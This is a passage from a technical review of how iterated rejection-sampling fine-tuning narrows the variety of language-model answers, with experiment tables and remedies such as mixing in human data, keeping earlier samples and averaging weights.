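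*Beyond Human Data* keeps at most ten accepted samples per problem and credits this limit with ensuring diversity in the training data. But if developers choose the ten at random, the limit makes it more likely that some strategies for a problem are lost by chance. This drift removes about 3 percent of the variety in strategy per round with 29 accepted samples and 10 percent with ten, which compounds to 27 percent over three rounds. Choosing the ten to cover as many strategies as possible would avoid this.

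### More attempts at hard problems

A limit doesn't help when a problem has only one or two accepted samples. *DART-Math* (2024) addresses this by drawing more samples for harder problems. To collect ten correct answers, a model needs about 11 attempts at a problem it solves 90 percent of the time and about 200 at one it solves 5 percent of the time.

Four base models were more accurate on most benchmarks when trained on this data than when trained with ordinary rejection sampling. The method made little difference on GSM8K. The paper predicted this because ordinary sampling is less biased towards easy problems when most problems are easy. Extra attempts should also protect rare strategies on hard problems by increasing the number of accepted samples, but they don't change the proportion of attempts that use each strategy.

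Ding and colleagues tried to get correct answers to hard problems more cheaply, by giving the model help. After drawing eight answers to every problem, they resampled each problem on which fewer than half were correct. They compared four kinds of help: the correct final answer, the full human solution, feedback on a failed attempt from Llama3-70B-Instruct, and the opening steps of the human solution. They also tested extra attempts without help. These are the results for Llama3-8B, with samples drawn at temperature 0.7 and accuracy measured by greedy decoding:

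| Resampling of hard problems | Samples drawn | Training problems solved | Accuracy, three training tasks | Accuracy, three other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 68.6 | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Up to 64 attempts, no help | 850,000 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Up to 128 attempts, no help | 1,260,000 | 88.7 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Final answer given | 310,000 | 98.5 | 38.7 | 40.2 |
| Full solution given | 290,000 | 99.8 | 39.1 | 41.1 |
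| Feedback given | 310,000 | 97.3 | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Opening steps given | 320,000 | 90.2 | 41.6 | 41.3 |

The last three columns are percentages. All four kinds of help gave higher accuracy than 128 unaided attempts, using about a quarter as many samples.

Solving more training problems did not by itself make a better model. Of the four kinds of help, giving the model the opening steps led it to solve the fewest problems, but produced the highest accuracy on the training tasks for three of the four base models. Ding and colleagues suggest that the opening steps make the reasoning more varied because the model continues from different starting points. When given the full solution, the model tended to skip steps. It may also have copied the human strategy, in which case an accepted sample would add a new problem to the training set but not the model's own way of solving it. The experiment measured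 accuracy and the number of problems solved, so it doesn't show whether answers to the same problem became more varied.

### Choosing samples for their differences

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) selected samples directly for diversity and measured the result. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human solutions, then ran up to six rounds of preference training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In each round, they drew 10 or 50 answers per problem at temperature 0.7 and formed up to five pairs from them. The loss combined DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, and each round started from the previous round's model.

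The selection program first removes outliers, meaning answers whose embeddings lie far from all the others. It then picks one answer at random and keeps adding whichever remaining answer makes the chosen set most diverse. Qin and colleagues included the outlier step because selecting for diversity alone could lower accuracy, probably by picking answers that were unusual but poor. They also tested a larger pool that included the samples from all earlier rounds.

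For GSM8K, the table gives each method's most accurate round. The two diversity scores cover correct answers only:

| Samples per round and method | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, random pairs | 0.345 | 0.111 | 70.4 | 97.6 |
| 50, random pairs | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8 | 97.5 |
| 50, with earlier rounds | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6 | 97.4 |
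| 50, with selection | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6 | 97.6 |
| 50, with both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2 | 97.2 |

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 50 without selection slightly reduced diversity. One possible reason is that larger batches may bring more easy problems into training. A problem needs at least one wrong answer to form a pair, and a problem that the model solves 98 percent of the time yields a wrong answer in 18 percent of batches of 10 but in 64 percent of batches of 50. Qin and colleagues found that, over the rounds, diversity among correct answers fell by 43.8 percent on the easiest problems and by 19.7 percent on the hardest.

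Selection reversed the effect of the larger batches. It raised the distinct n-gram score by 42 percent with 50 samples to choose from, compared with 12 percent with ten. On the harder MATH problems, selection and earlier samples together raised the two scores by 13 and 20 percent. Accuracy was 19.4 percent, compared with 18.6 percent for random pairs, but the share of problems solved within 50 attempts was 58.6 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for random pairs.

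The program selected answers by the same two metrics that appear in the table, so some of the rise in those scores is expected. Qin and colleagues therefore checked other measures, including scores from two newer embedding models and, on GSM8K, the number of different equation sequences, and all of them improved. This makes it less likely that selection only exploited a weakness in one metric, but Lee and colleagues' tests suggest that rewording can raise all of these scores. A judge that groups answers by strategy would give a clearer result.

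Keeping old samples also gave higher diversity than drawing new ones. In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues grew the pool from 10 to 60 answers per problem over six rounds, either by keeping earlier samples or by sampling more from the latest model. Keeping earlier samples took 60 draws per problem in total, while sampling more took 210. More draws can't easily recover a strategy that the latest model has almost stopped using.

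### A filter for repetitive text

When there is no correct answer to check, a filter for variety can replace the usual quality test. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, ran six generations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long articles, stories and other texts. Each generation produced 80 documents at temperature 1.0, and Mitchell then trained the previous model on 40 of them. Mitchell chose the 40 at random in one run and kept those with the highest entropy rate in another.

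This measure needs only the text. At each word i, a program counts how many words it must read before it has a sequence that hasn't occurred earlier in the document. If this length is Λᵢ and the document has n words, the estimated entropy rate is

Ĥ = n log₂ n / Σᵢ Λᵢ.

Repetitive documents have long matches and a low rate. By the sixth generation, the average rate was 0.79 bits per word with random selection and 1.43 with the filter. For 1,500-word documents, the length used in the calculation, these rates correspond to average Λ values of about 13 and 7 words. The filtered run's documents also had 42 percent more distinct three-word sequences and a 30 percent larger vocabulary.

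Other filters with a similar aim had much smaller effects. Keeping the documents that were hardest to compress with gzip, a standard compression program, raised the number of distinct three-word sequences by 17 percent. Keeping those with the fewest repeated four-word sequences had no detectable effect, even though this targeted repetition directly. A filter based on the model's token entropy also had no detectable effect, because after one generation nearly all documents had similar scores and the selection was almost random.

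A filter can also speed up the loss. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Guo and colleagues in which filtering for grammatical acceptability made diversity fall faster, because it kept conventional text and discarded inventive text. Mitchell concludes that a filter's design determines whether it helps or hurts diversity. Nakamura and colleagues' experiment supports this, because keeping the text that was least predictable to their model reduced the diversity between texts.

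The entropy-rate filter slowed the decline but did not stop it, and it had no significant effect on accuracy on three general benchmarks. Because it scores each document separately, forty copies of one richly worded article would all pass. The filter therefore protects variety within a text more directly than variety among answers to the same prompt. It would also have very little to measure in a short maths solution.

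### Raising the temperature

A higher sampling temperature makes rare tokens more likely, which also makes some rare answers more likely. Suppose again that temperature acts on whole strategies, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1.5 the shares become 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16. The chance that ten accepted samples include none that use the rarest strategy falls from 35 to 18 percent.

Mistakes become more likely in the same way. If a model has a 99 percent chance of sampling the right token at a given step and a 1 percent chance of sampling one particular wrong token, a temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of error to 4.5 percent. The chance of completing 20 such steps without an error would then fall from 82 percent to 40 percent. The filter removes most of the failures, but the developers must draw more samples to get the same number of correct ones.

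Gurung and colleagues found this trade-off on hard programming problems. With four attempts at each of 1,833 problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 42 at temperature 0.85 and 64 at temperature 1.5. At temperature 2.5, its output degraded so much that it solved only 34.

The additional answers may not use new strategies. If a model's first few words nearly always lead to the per-minute method, a moderately higher temperature will mostly produce more ways of phrasing that method. In Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiments, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 preserved more varied wording, but the experiments don't show whether it also preserved more varied strategies.

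The best temperature can also change during training. In every round, *B-STaR* (2024) resets both the temperature and the minimum reward for accepting an answer, choosing the pair with the highest "balance score". This score is meant to balance exploration (finding new answers) with exploitation (making use of good ones). It was calculated on only 600 MATH problems, so the search added little computation. The number of samples per problem was kept as high as computing resources allowed, because more samples generally helped in early trials.

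This fits with Llama 2-Chat, whose best sampling temperature rose during training. If a model's output distribution sharpens each round, training data sampled at a fixed temperature will become less varied. But the best temperature depends on how exploration is scored. If rewordings count as exploration, the chosen temperature could rise without the model finding any new strategies.

### Planning several strategies first

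Gurung and colleagues tried to vary the strategy behind each answer, rather than drawing independent answers and hoping they differ. They had the model propose several strategies in one planning call and then write a full answer for each in a separate call. They compared two ways of planning.

Their own method, GROOT, prompts the model for a decision tree. For Weng's problem, the first branch might be whether to convert the hourly pay to a rate per minute or the minutes to hours. Converting the minutes to hours could then branch into calculating the fraction of an hour first or doing everything in one expression. The model picks four paths through the tree and summarises each as a plan. Any two paths differ in at least one decision, so the plans should differ in more than wording.

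The other method adapts Verbalized Sampling, a prompting technique in which a model lists several answers with an estimated probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings makes a model favour typical answers, and that asking for a whole distribution can avoid this. Gurung and colleagues asked the model for four strategies instead of four finished answers.

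The stated probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not matter much. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method does about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, and sometimes worse. A model writing a list can use its earlier entries to avoid repeating them, which isn't possible when each answer is sampled independently.

The prompt for each full answer includes the plan as a hidden instruction, which tells the model to reason as if the idea were its own. The researchers discard answers that mention the instruction and keep the rest if they pass the tests. For training, they pair each kept answer with only the original problem, so the trained model needs no planning call.

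Separating the plan from the solution also lets developers set a different temperature for each. When Gurung and colleagues raised the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of training problems GROOT solved rose from 146 to 169, averaged over several solution temperatures. Raising the solution temperature helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 the average fell to 141. This supports the idea that high temperatures are more useful for choosing a strategy than for carrying it out.

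### Results on hard programming problems

The main experiment was a single round of fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training problems were ones that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. For testing, the researchers used problems from two other collections, LiveCodeBench and OJBench, that met the same condition. They estimated pass@k from 128 answers per problem at temperature 0.85. These are the averages for the two collections, in percent:

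| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling at temperature 1.5, 4 per problem | 0.3 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 per problem | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| GROOT, 4 per problem | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| Verbalized strategies, 4 per problem | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary sampling, incorrect answers only | 0.2 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
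| GROOT, incorrect answers only | 1.1 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Verbalized strategies, incorrect answers only | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

Every row except the third used the ordinary temperatures, 0.85 for writing answers and 0.45 for planning. Planned strategies roughly tripled the original model's pass@64, while drawing sixteen times as many ordinary samples raised it by 1.3 points. Drawing 64 samples at temperature 1.5 gave 7.9 percent, about the same as drawing four.

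The difference was smaller on the full test collections, which include easier problems. Average pass@64 was 34.3 percent for the original model, 40.9 for GROOT and 42.0 for verbalized strategies. Pass@1 fell from 21.8 percent to 20.6 and 20.9, respectively. The length limit may explain part of this drop, because when answers could be twice as long, both models had a higher pass@1 than the model trained on ordinary samples.

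### Is variety the cause?

Planned sampling also produced more correct answers to train on, but this is not the main reason for the gain. At four samples per problem, GROOT produced 220 correct answers for the training set and verbalized strategies produced 194, while ordinary sampling produced only 44. Drawing 64 ordinary samples per problem raised that number to 749, yet training on them still led to a much lower pass@64 than planned sampling did.

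The runs trained on incorrect answers had training sets of roughly similar size, since four attempts at each of 1,833 problems give up to 7,332 answers, nearly all of them wrong. Even so, incorrect answers from planned sampling raised pass@64 to 12.8 and 14.8 percent, while those from ordinary sampling left it at 5.5 percent. A wrong program can still follow a reasonable strategy, and a model may learn to try that strategy on a problem where it can carry it out. Training on only the correct answers from planned sampling gave the best results, so correctness still helped.

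The extra compute for the planning call doesn't explain the gain either. With four answers per problem, the call adds about 25 percent to the compute used for sampling, and doubling the number of ordinary samples to eight gave a pass@64 of only 5.3 percent.

Answer length is a more serious confound. The model trained on ordinary samples hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens in 3 percent of its answers to the training problems, compared with 28 percent for the GROOT model and 33 percent for the verbalized-strategy model. The models trained on planned samples therefore reasoned for longer and used more computation over the same number of attempts, and longer reasoning can by itself help on hard problems.

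Planning could also improve answers without making them more varied. The GROOT prompt tells the model to check formulas against the problem's examples, and the other prompt asks for a full line of reasoning in ten to fifteen sentences. To test this directly, one could have the model write four equally detailed plans, each without seeing the others, and then train it on the resulting answers. If pass@64 stayed the same, careful planning would be the cause, and if it fell back, the cause would be the differences between the plans.

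Most of the variety in GROOT's filtered training set was also between problems. Its 220 correct answers came from 155 problems, an average of 1.4 per problem, so few problems could have contributed two strategies, let alone four. The model may have learned a general habit of trying less obvious methods. Pass@64 doesn't measure the number of strategies, so we can't tell from this result whether the model now solves any one problem in more ways.

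Gurung and colleagues emphasise that a small model's own varied answers can be better training data than ordinary samples from a much larger model. With the longer limit of about 16,000 tokens, training on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher gave a pass@64 of 13.4 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for the small model's GROOT samples and 22.8 percent for its verbalized strategies. They also report that the small model's incorrect answers were better training data than the teacher's correct ones. At the shorter limit, the small model's varied samples still did better on the two held-out collections, where the teacher's samples gave 12.4 percent, but the teacher's samples did better on new problems from the collection used for training, with 36.5 percent against 26.4 and 29.1.

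### Planning chapters of a story

In a second task, which had no checker, Gurung and colleagues asked the model to plan about the next 200 words of a published book. They scored each plan by how much it lowered the original model's perplexity on the real passage, and trained on plans that lowered it by at least 20 percent.

On new books, they counted the passages for which at least one of 32 plans lowered perplexity by 10 percent or more. The share was 9.5 percent for the original model, 9.7 percent for the model trained on ordinary samples, 15.0 percent for GROOT and 16.6 percent for verbalized strategies. When they trained on the worst plans from each method, planned sampling still did better, but by a smaller margin, with 11.1 and 13.4 percent against 9.7 percent.

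A plan scores well when it predicts what the author wrote, so a different but equally good continuation would score badly. The result therefore shows that varied training helps a model reach a particular target more often, which is not quite the same as writing more varied stories.

### Does the advantage last?

Gurung and colleagues did not repeat the sampling and fine-tuning, so the best evidence about further training comes from the reinforcement learning they ran afterwards. For programming they used a variant designed to preserve pass@k. These are the pass@64 averages on hard problems from the two held-out collections. The researchers chose the problems separately for Qwen and Nemotron, taking those that each original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, so the two sets overlap but are not the same:

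| Starting model | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Nemotron3-Nano-4B, before | Nemotron3-Nano-4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary sampling | 5.2 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 33.3 |
| GROOT | 15.5 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 31.0 |
| Verbalized strategies | 17.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 33.6 |

With Qwen, both models trained on planned samples kept a clear lead, but the one trained on verbalized strategies lost some of its ability to solve problems within 64 attempts. The two methods differed more in story planning. By the 10 percent standard, GROOT rose from 15.0 to 26.3 percent of passages, while verbalized strategies fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percent, slightly below the original model's score. The size of this difference is uncertain because the story experiments used only one reinforcement-learning run per starting model, and the reward also penalised generic plans.

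With Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, planned sampling again did well before reinforcement learning, but almost none of the advantage remained afterwards. The benefit was mainly that reinforcement learning went faster. The model trained on verbalized strategies reached a pass@8 of 40 percent on validation problems after 28 steps, compared with 48 for GROOT, 64 for ordinary sampling and 68 for the original model. The researchers fine-tuned each Nemotron model only once, and the results before reinforcement learning varied in ways that are hard to explain. Eight ordinary samples per problem gave a pass@64 of 14.9 percent, but 64 samples gave only 11.9 percent. Differences of a few points between the Nemotron models may therefore be noise.

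*PRISM* (2026) takes a related approach, training a model so that developers can steer it towards different kinds of correct answer when they sample. It reports that this preserves diversity during reinforcement learning on maths and code, and avoids the collapse seen after ordinary fine-tuning. In iterated fine-tuning, planning or steering could bring back strategies that the model rarely samples, provided that each round of training leaves it able to produce them when prompted.

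## Does it help to bring back human data, earlier rounds or the original weights?

It probably helps, although few experiments have tested these remedies inside a filtered loop. In theory, including a fixed share of human-written answers in every round keeps the model from losing any strategy that people use. In one set of experiments, adding samples from earlier rounds raised two diversity scores by more than 10 percent. In another, averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of an earlier version recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k.

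### A fixed share of human answers

Suppose that people wrote a fraction *a* of the training answers to each problem in every round, and that the rest are accepted samples. If fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in the training set exactly, a strategy's share in the next model is

next share = (1 − *a*) · (share among accepted samples) + *a* · h,

where h is the strategy's share of the human answers. The first term can't be negative, so the share never falls below *a* · h, whatever the filter does. With *a* = 0.2 and h = 0.1, this minimum is 2 percent.

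If the filter is neutral, meaning that it leaves the odds between correct strategies unchanged, a rare strategy also recovers. Each round closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the model's share and the human share, so after t rounds

p(t) = h + (1 − *a*)^t · (p(0) − h).

With the same values of *a* and h, a strategy that has dropped to 1 percent returns to 2.8 percent after one round and 7.1 percent after five. Even a strategy that the model has lost completely, which more sampling from the model could never recover, reaches 6.7 percent after five rounds.

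Human answers also limit the random losses from small samples. With only K accepted samples per problem, the chance that two correct answers use different strategies eventually falls to zero. If there are enough human answers to represent their shares exactly, mixing them in makes this chance settle, on average, at

(1 − m) / (1 − m · (1 − 1/K)), where m = (1 − *a*)²,

times its value in the human data. For *a* = 0.2, that is 85 percent with K = 10 and 69 percent with K = 4. Population geneticists know the same effect as migration, in which a few newcomers per generation stop a small population from losing all its variation.

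The result is less favourable if each round also sharpens the model. In the earlier temperature example, three strategies had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If human answers have the same shares, then with sampling at temperature 0.7 and *a* = 0.2, the model's shares settle at about 0.89, 0.09 and 0.025. The rarest strategy keeps only a quarter of its human share, but 64 attempts would still include it about 80 percent of the time. Without human answers, its share would fall to about 0.00002 after five rounds.

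A judge that ranks answers can push a strategy down to the minimum by never selecting it. Ferbach and colleagues analyse this kind of mixture in their model of users choosing among generated images. They prove that a fixed share *a* of reference data keeps the KL divergence from the optimal distribution bounded, while the average reward still rises above that of the reference data. Their guaranteed gain is proportional to *a*²(1 − *a*). This is probably far below the real gain when *a* is small, because the formula approaches zero as *a* does, while selection without any reference data would eventually reach the highest reward.

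### When the human answers are narrow

The mixing rule moves the model towards the human answers even when they are less varied than its own. If people never use a particular correct strategy, h is zero, and with *a* = 0.2 the strategy's share falls from 10 percent to 3.3 percent after five rounds, whereas a neutral filter would have kept the strategy.

This could easily happen with GSM8K, which has one human solution per problem. For each problem, h is 1 for the strategy in that solution and 0 for every other. If the rule applied to each problem separately, only one strategy per problem would eventually remain. But all problems share the same weights, so human solutions to similar problems can preserve other strategies, and the relevant h is closer to a strategy's share of human solutions across a family of problems. Human solutions made up about 7,500 of the 47,000 examples in Yuan and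 colleagues' training set, so *a* was about 0.16.

Some evidence suggests that human answers contain approaches that models seldom produce. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that training on synthetic programs came within one point of the pass@1 achieved by training on human-written ones, but that the human programs offered broader coverage. Costello and colleagues likewise found that human solutions gave a higher pass@20, but a lower pass@1, than the model's own correct answers.

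Human answers are expensive, so it matters where developers use them. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure that converges to an optimal model even if almost all of the non-synthetic data is poor. In their experiments, concentrating labelling effort on the hardest examples improved performance. They studied performance and not variety, but a loop also loses strategies by chance most easily on hard problems.

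### Replacing or accumulating data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the original data in the training set. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, at temperature 0.3 or 1.0, with no filtering. They trained the next model from scratch on either the newest stories alone or all the stories so far, including the originals.

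When new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out original stories rose with each generation, and it rose faster at the lower temperature. The loss stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated instead. Accumulation also gave later models more text to learn from, so the researchers tested replacing the old stories with equally large sets of new ones. Performance still got worse, though more slowly.

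The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this is evidence for keeping the original data, whether a person or a model wrote it. The loss would rise if a model stopped producing rare kinds of story, but it doesn't measure how many different answers the model gives to one prompt.

The same paper has more direct evidence about variety, from image models trained on photographs of faces. With replacement, the generated faces became less varied until they all looked alike. With accumulation, they still differed in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate rarer details such as glasses, even though every original photograph was still in the training set.

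Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where they can calculate the error exactly. If new data replaces the old, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If data accumulates, it is only

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the factors are 10 and 1.55. The newest data makes up only 1/n of the accumulated set, so its random errors have less and less influence.

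The share of original data also shrinks towards zero, and researchers disagree about whether accumulation is then enough. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, sets out the dispute. Some work finds that degradation persists unless the synthetic share of the data vanishes, while other work finds that error probably doesn't grow without limit even when the human share vanishes. Both can be true, since error can stay above its original level without continuing to grow.

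Another option is to add new real data each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites work in which this prevented collapse. In Briesch and colleagues' unfiltered experiments, however, fresh data only slowed the loss of variety. The mixing rule allows this decline because it guarantees only a minimum level of variety.

No published experiment seems to vary the share of human data inside a filtered loop for language models. The closest is in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), which used generated images of handwritten digits and a verifier as the filter. The researchers trained the first model on between 1,000 and 60,000 real images. With small and medium starting sets, filtering improved the image score in the early rounds and then kept it stable, while unfiltered retraining quickly made it worse. This shows how filtering interacts with the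 amount of real data used to train the first model, but not the effect of adding more or less real data in later rounds. The score also combines quality and variety in one number.

### Keeping samples from earlier rounds

The series in the regression result also describes drift. Suppose a loop draws K accepted samples per problem in each round and trains on those from all rounds so far. On average, round t then multiplies the chance that two correct answers use different strategies by 1 − 1/(K·t²). If each round's samples instead replace the previous round's, the factor is 1 − 1/K.

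| Accepted samples per problem and round | Variety left after five rounds, replacing | Variety left after five rounds, accumulating | Long-run level, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 67% | 64% |
| 10 | 59% | 86% | 84% |

Most of the loss under accumulation comes in the first round, when there are no earlier samples to draw on. Developers should therefore collect as many accepted samples as they can in that round.

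Adding each round's samples to those from earlier rounds slows sharpening but doesn't stop it. With the same three strategies and sampling at temperature 0.7, the rarest strategy's share falls from 10 percent to 2 percent in five rounds, compared with 0.002 percent when new samples replace the old ones. The share keeps falling because the early samples become a smaller part of the training set each time. Keeping the first round's samples at a fixed proportion of the training set would prevent the strategy's share from falling below some minimum, just as human answers do.

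Meta trained the third version of Llama 2-Chat only on samples from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming verse. The developers then added the best samples from all earlier iterations. They report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures, and they had noticed the decline by reading outputs rather than with a benchmark.

The developers suggest that the model had forgotten how to rhyme, which is different from losing diversity. A model could rhyme perfectly and still write almost the same poem every time. The case does suggest a limit to restarting from the base model. The developers say that each new version started there, but this evidently didn't prevent the loss of rhyming ability when the data came only from the previous version.

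Qin and colleagues measured diversity directly in GSM8K runs with 50 answers per problem. Adding samples from earlier rounds raised the distinct n-gram score by 13 percent and embedding distance by 11 percent. They trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Some of the gain may also come from older phrasings of the same strategies.

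### Restarting from base

Developers restart from the original weights, as in STaR and ReST-EM, mainly to avoid overfitting and improve performance, so any benefit to output diversity would be a side effect.

Restarting from the base model could plausibly help because fine-tuning never fits the data exactly. If some fraction of the starting model's behaviour remains after each round, the mixing rule applies again, with that fraction in place of *a* and the base model's strategies in place of the human ones. Continuing from the last model also preserves some of that model's behaviour, but that behaviour has already narrowed. Restarting should therefore protect variety best when each round of training is light, because heavy training would leave little of the base model's behaviour and the new model would learn nearly all of its strategies from the last model's samples.

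The experimental evidence that restarting preserves diversity is weak. Havrilla and colleagues' restarted runs became more varied for two rounds, and Zhao and colleagues' restarted runs kept using several answer formats, but neither team ran the same loop without restarting. Liu and Han found almost identical diversity scores with and without restarting, but diversity barely fell in either case, so there was little loss for restarting to prevent.

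### Averaging weights

Developers can also combine the original weights with the trained ones after training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* applies a method called WiSE-FT, which calculates each weight of a new model as

w = δ · w(early) + (1 − δ) · w(late).

The early weights were taken after one epoch of fine-tuning, not from the pre-trained model, and δ was usually ½. The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on rephrased maths problems, without iterated rounds, and tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on problems from GSM8K and MATH.

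Without averaging, pass@1 rose throughout the ten epochs, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Averaging almost completely recovered pass@k and improved pass@1. On MATH-500, the averaged Gemma model scored 5 to 7 percent higher than the final fine-tuned model when a majority vote or a reward model chose among several answers.

Averaging the weights worked better than raising the sampling temperature. Both made success rates less extreme, with fewer problems that the model almost always or almost never solved. But averaging the weights raised mean accuracy, while sampling from the final model at temperature 1.5 lowered it. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either the final model or an earlier version with the best pass@4, and it needed less data.

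A simplified case suggests why averaging can help with both. If a model's logits depend linearly on its weights, averaging two models' weights equally makes each answer's probability proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two models. Suppose both models solve a problem 60 percent of the time, but one makes mistake X 30 percent of the time and mistake Y 10 percent of the time, while the other does the reverse. The averaged model is right 63 percent of the time, because the two models give the correct answer the same probability but give each mistake different probabilities.

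By the same calculation, averaging the two models can give a strategy a smaller share than mixing their outputs equally would. In the three-strategy example, a strategy with a 10 percent share in the early model and 0.5 percent in the late one gets about 2 percent in the average model, compared with about 5 percent in the mixture. If the late model had lost the strategy completely, the average would not restore it. Real networks aren't linear, so these figures are only a guide.

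Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, averaged model weights in a pipeline much closer to iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to write proofs, which the Lean proof assistant checked. Late in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose while pass@k fell at larger k, such as 32. They therefore averaged the model's weights with the base model's after each stage and started the next stage from the result. They also used one averaged model to help generate data for the next round of fine-tuning, so any variety that averaging restored could carry over into that data.

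Lin and colleagues tried four ratios for averaging the base model's weights with those of models from three points in reinforcement learning. Giving more weight to the base model lowered pass@1, but pass@32 was highest at an intermediate ratio. Averaging helped more when the model could revise its proofs using error messages from Lean. They infer a gain in diversity from pass@k and did not count different proofs of the same theorem. The first training data also came from other provers, so the pipeline was partly distillation.

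If every round sharpens the distribution, the base model may need a large weight in the average. Under the linear simplification, sampling at temperature 0.7 and averaging with the base model after every round stops the sharpening only if the base model's weight is above 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, three strategies with initial shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 settle at about 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. With a weight of 0.2, the rarest strategy still disappears eventually. By contrast, any fixed share of human answers in the training data guarantees a minimum share for each strategy those answers contain.

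### Costs and failure conditions

| Remedy | Added cost | Evidence on variety | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | High if people must write new ones | Mostly theory; no test of different shares in a filtered language-model loop | People don't use the strategy, or the human share is too small |
| Samples from earlier rounds | Storage and longer training | Qin and colleagues measured higher diversity scores | The first round missed the strategy, or sharpening continues for many rounds |
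| Restart from base | Training must begin again each round | Indirect; one direct comparison found almost no difference | The training data is already narrow and the new model fits it closely |
| Averaging with earlier weights | Very little computation, plus tests to choose the ratio | Higher pass@k in two studies, but no count of strategies | The trained model has lost the strategy, or the earlier model has too little weight |

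Developers can combine these remedies, as Havrilla and colleagues did by accumulating samples and restarting from the base model. Each remedy addresses a weakness of the other. Old samples can return a missing strategy to the training data, and restarting keeps overfitting from building up as the model retrains on them every round.

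## When is narrowing a cost, and when is it the aim?

When a user takes one answer to a question that has a correct result, narrowing does little harm, and some of it is the purpose of training. It does harm when someone draws many answers and needs them to differ, as in search, voting, further training and open-ended writing. The main evidence for harm in search comes from reinforcement learning, not from iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

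### Moving the search into training

A user who asks once gains nothing from the other good answers a model could have given. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time. A user then needs 14 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and needs a checker to tell which attempt to trust. If training raises the success rate to 95 percent, one attempt is enough. Drawing 100 answers to each of 10,000 training problems takes a million samples. At 13 attempts saved per question, the savings match that number after about 77,000 questions, not counting the compute used for the fine-tuning itself.

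Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, turned this argument into a theory. They observe that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, and define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the answers it scores highest. In most of the theory, the score is the answer's log-probability under the original model, so the target is the single most likely answer to each prompt. One of their methods runs a round of best-of-N selection by this score, then fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Narrowing is the aim here by definition, but it need not be complete, because greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer once that answer has more than half the probability.

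The method works only if the original model gives that answer often enough to sample it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x),

where y* is the most likely answer to prompt x. The fraction 1/p is the average number of draws needed to see y* once. If p is 1/10 for half of the prompts and 1/1,000 for the rest, C is 505, so the difficult prompts determine almost all of it. To fail on no more than a fraction ε of prompts, best-of-N needs a number of samples per prompt proportional to C/ε. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities can avoid the dependence on C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid it, but only under further assumptions about the structure of the model.

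They tested the method by drawing 50 answers per problem at temperature 1 and fine-tuning on the most probable one. A single answer sampled from the fine-tuned model at temperature 1 was then more accurate than the original model's greedy answer. The relative gain for Phi-3.5-Mini was 19 percent on MATH, 12 percent on a set of logic questions and 2 percent on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they slightly overstate the gains. Probability is also a crude score because shorter answers tend to be more probable. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, choosing from more samples lowered accuracy because it favoured answers with too little reasoning.

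Narrowing this far is harder to justify when there is a checker. In the ideal loop, a model can be right every time and still use every strategy it started with. Dropping correct strategies helps a user who asks once only if the remaining ones are better in some way, such as being more reliable or shorter. Otherwise, it makes no difference to this user.

### What extra attempts need

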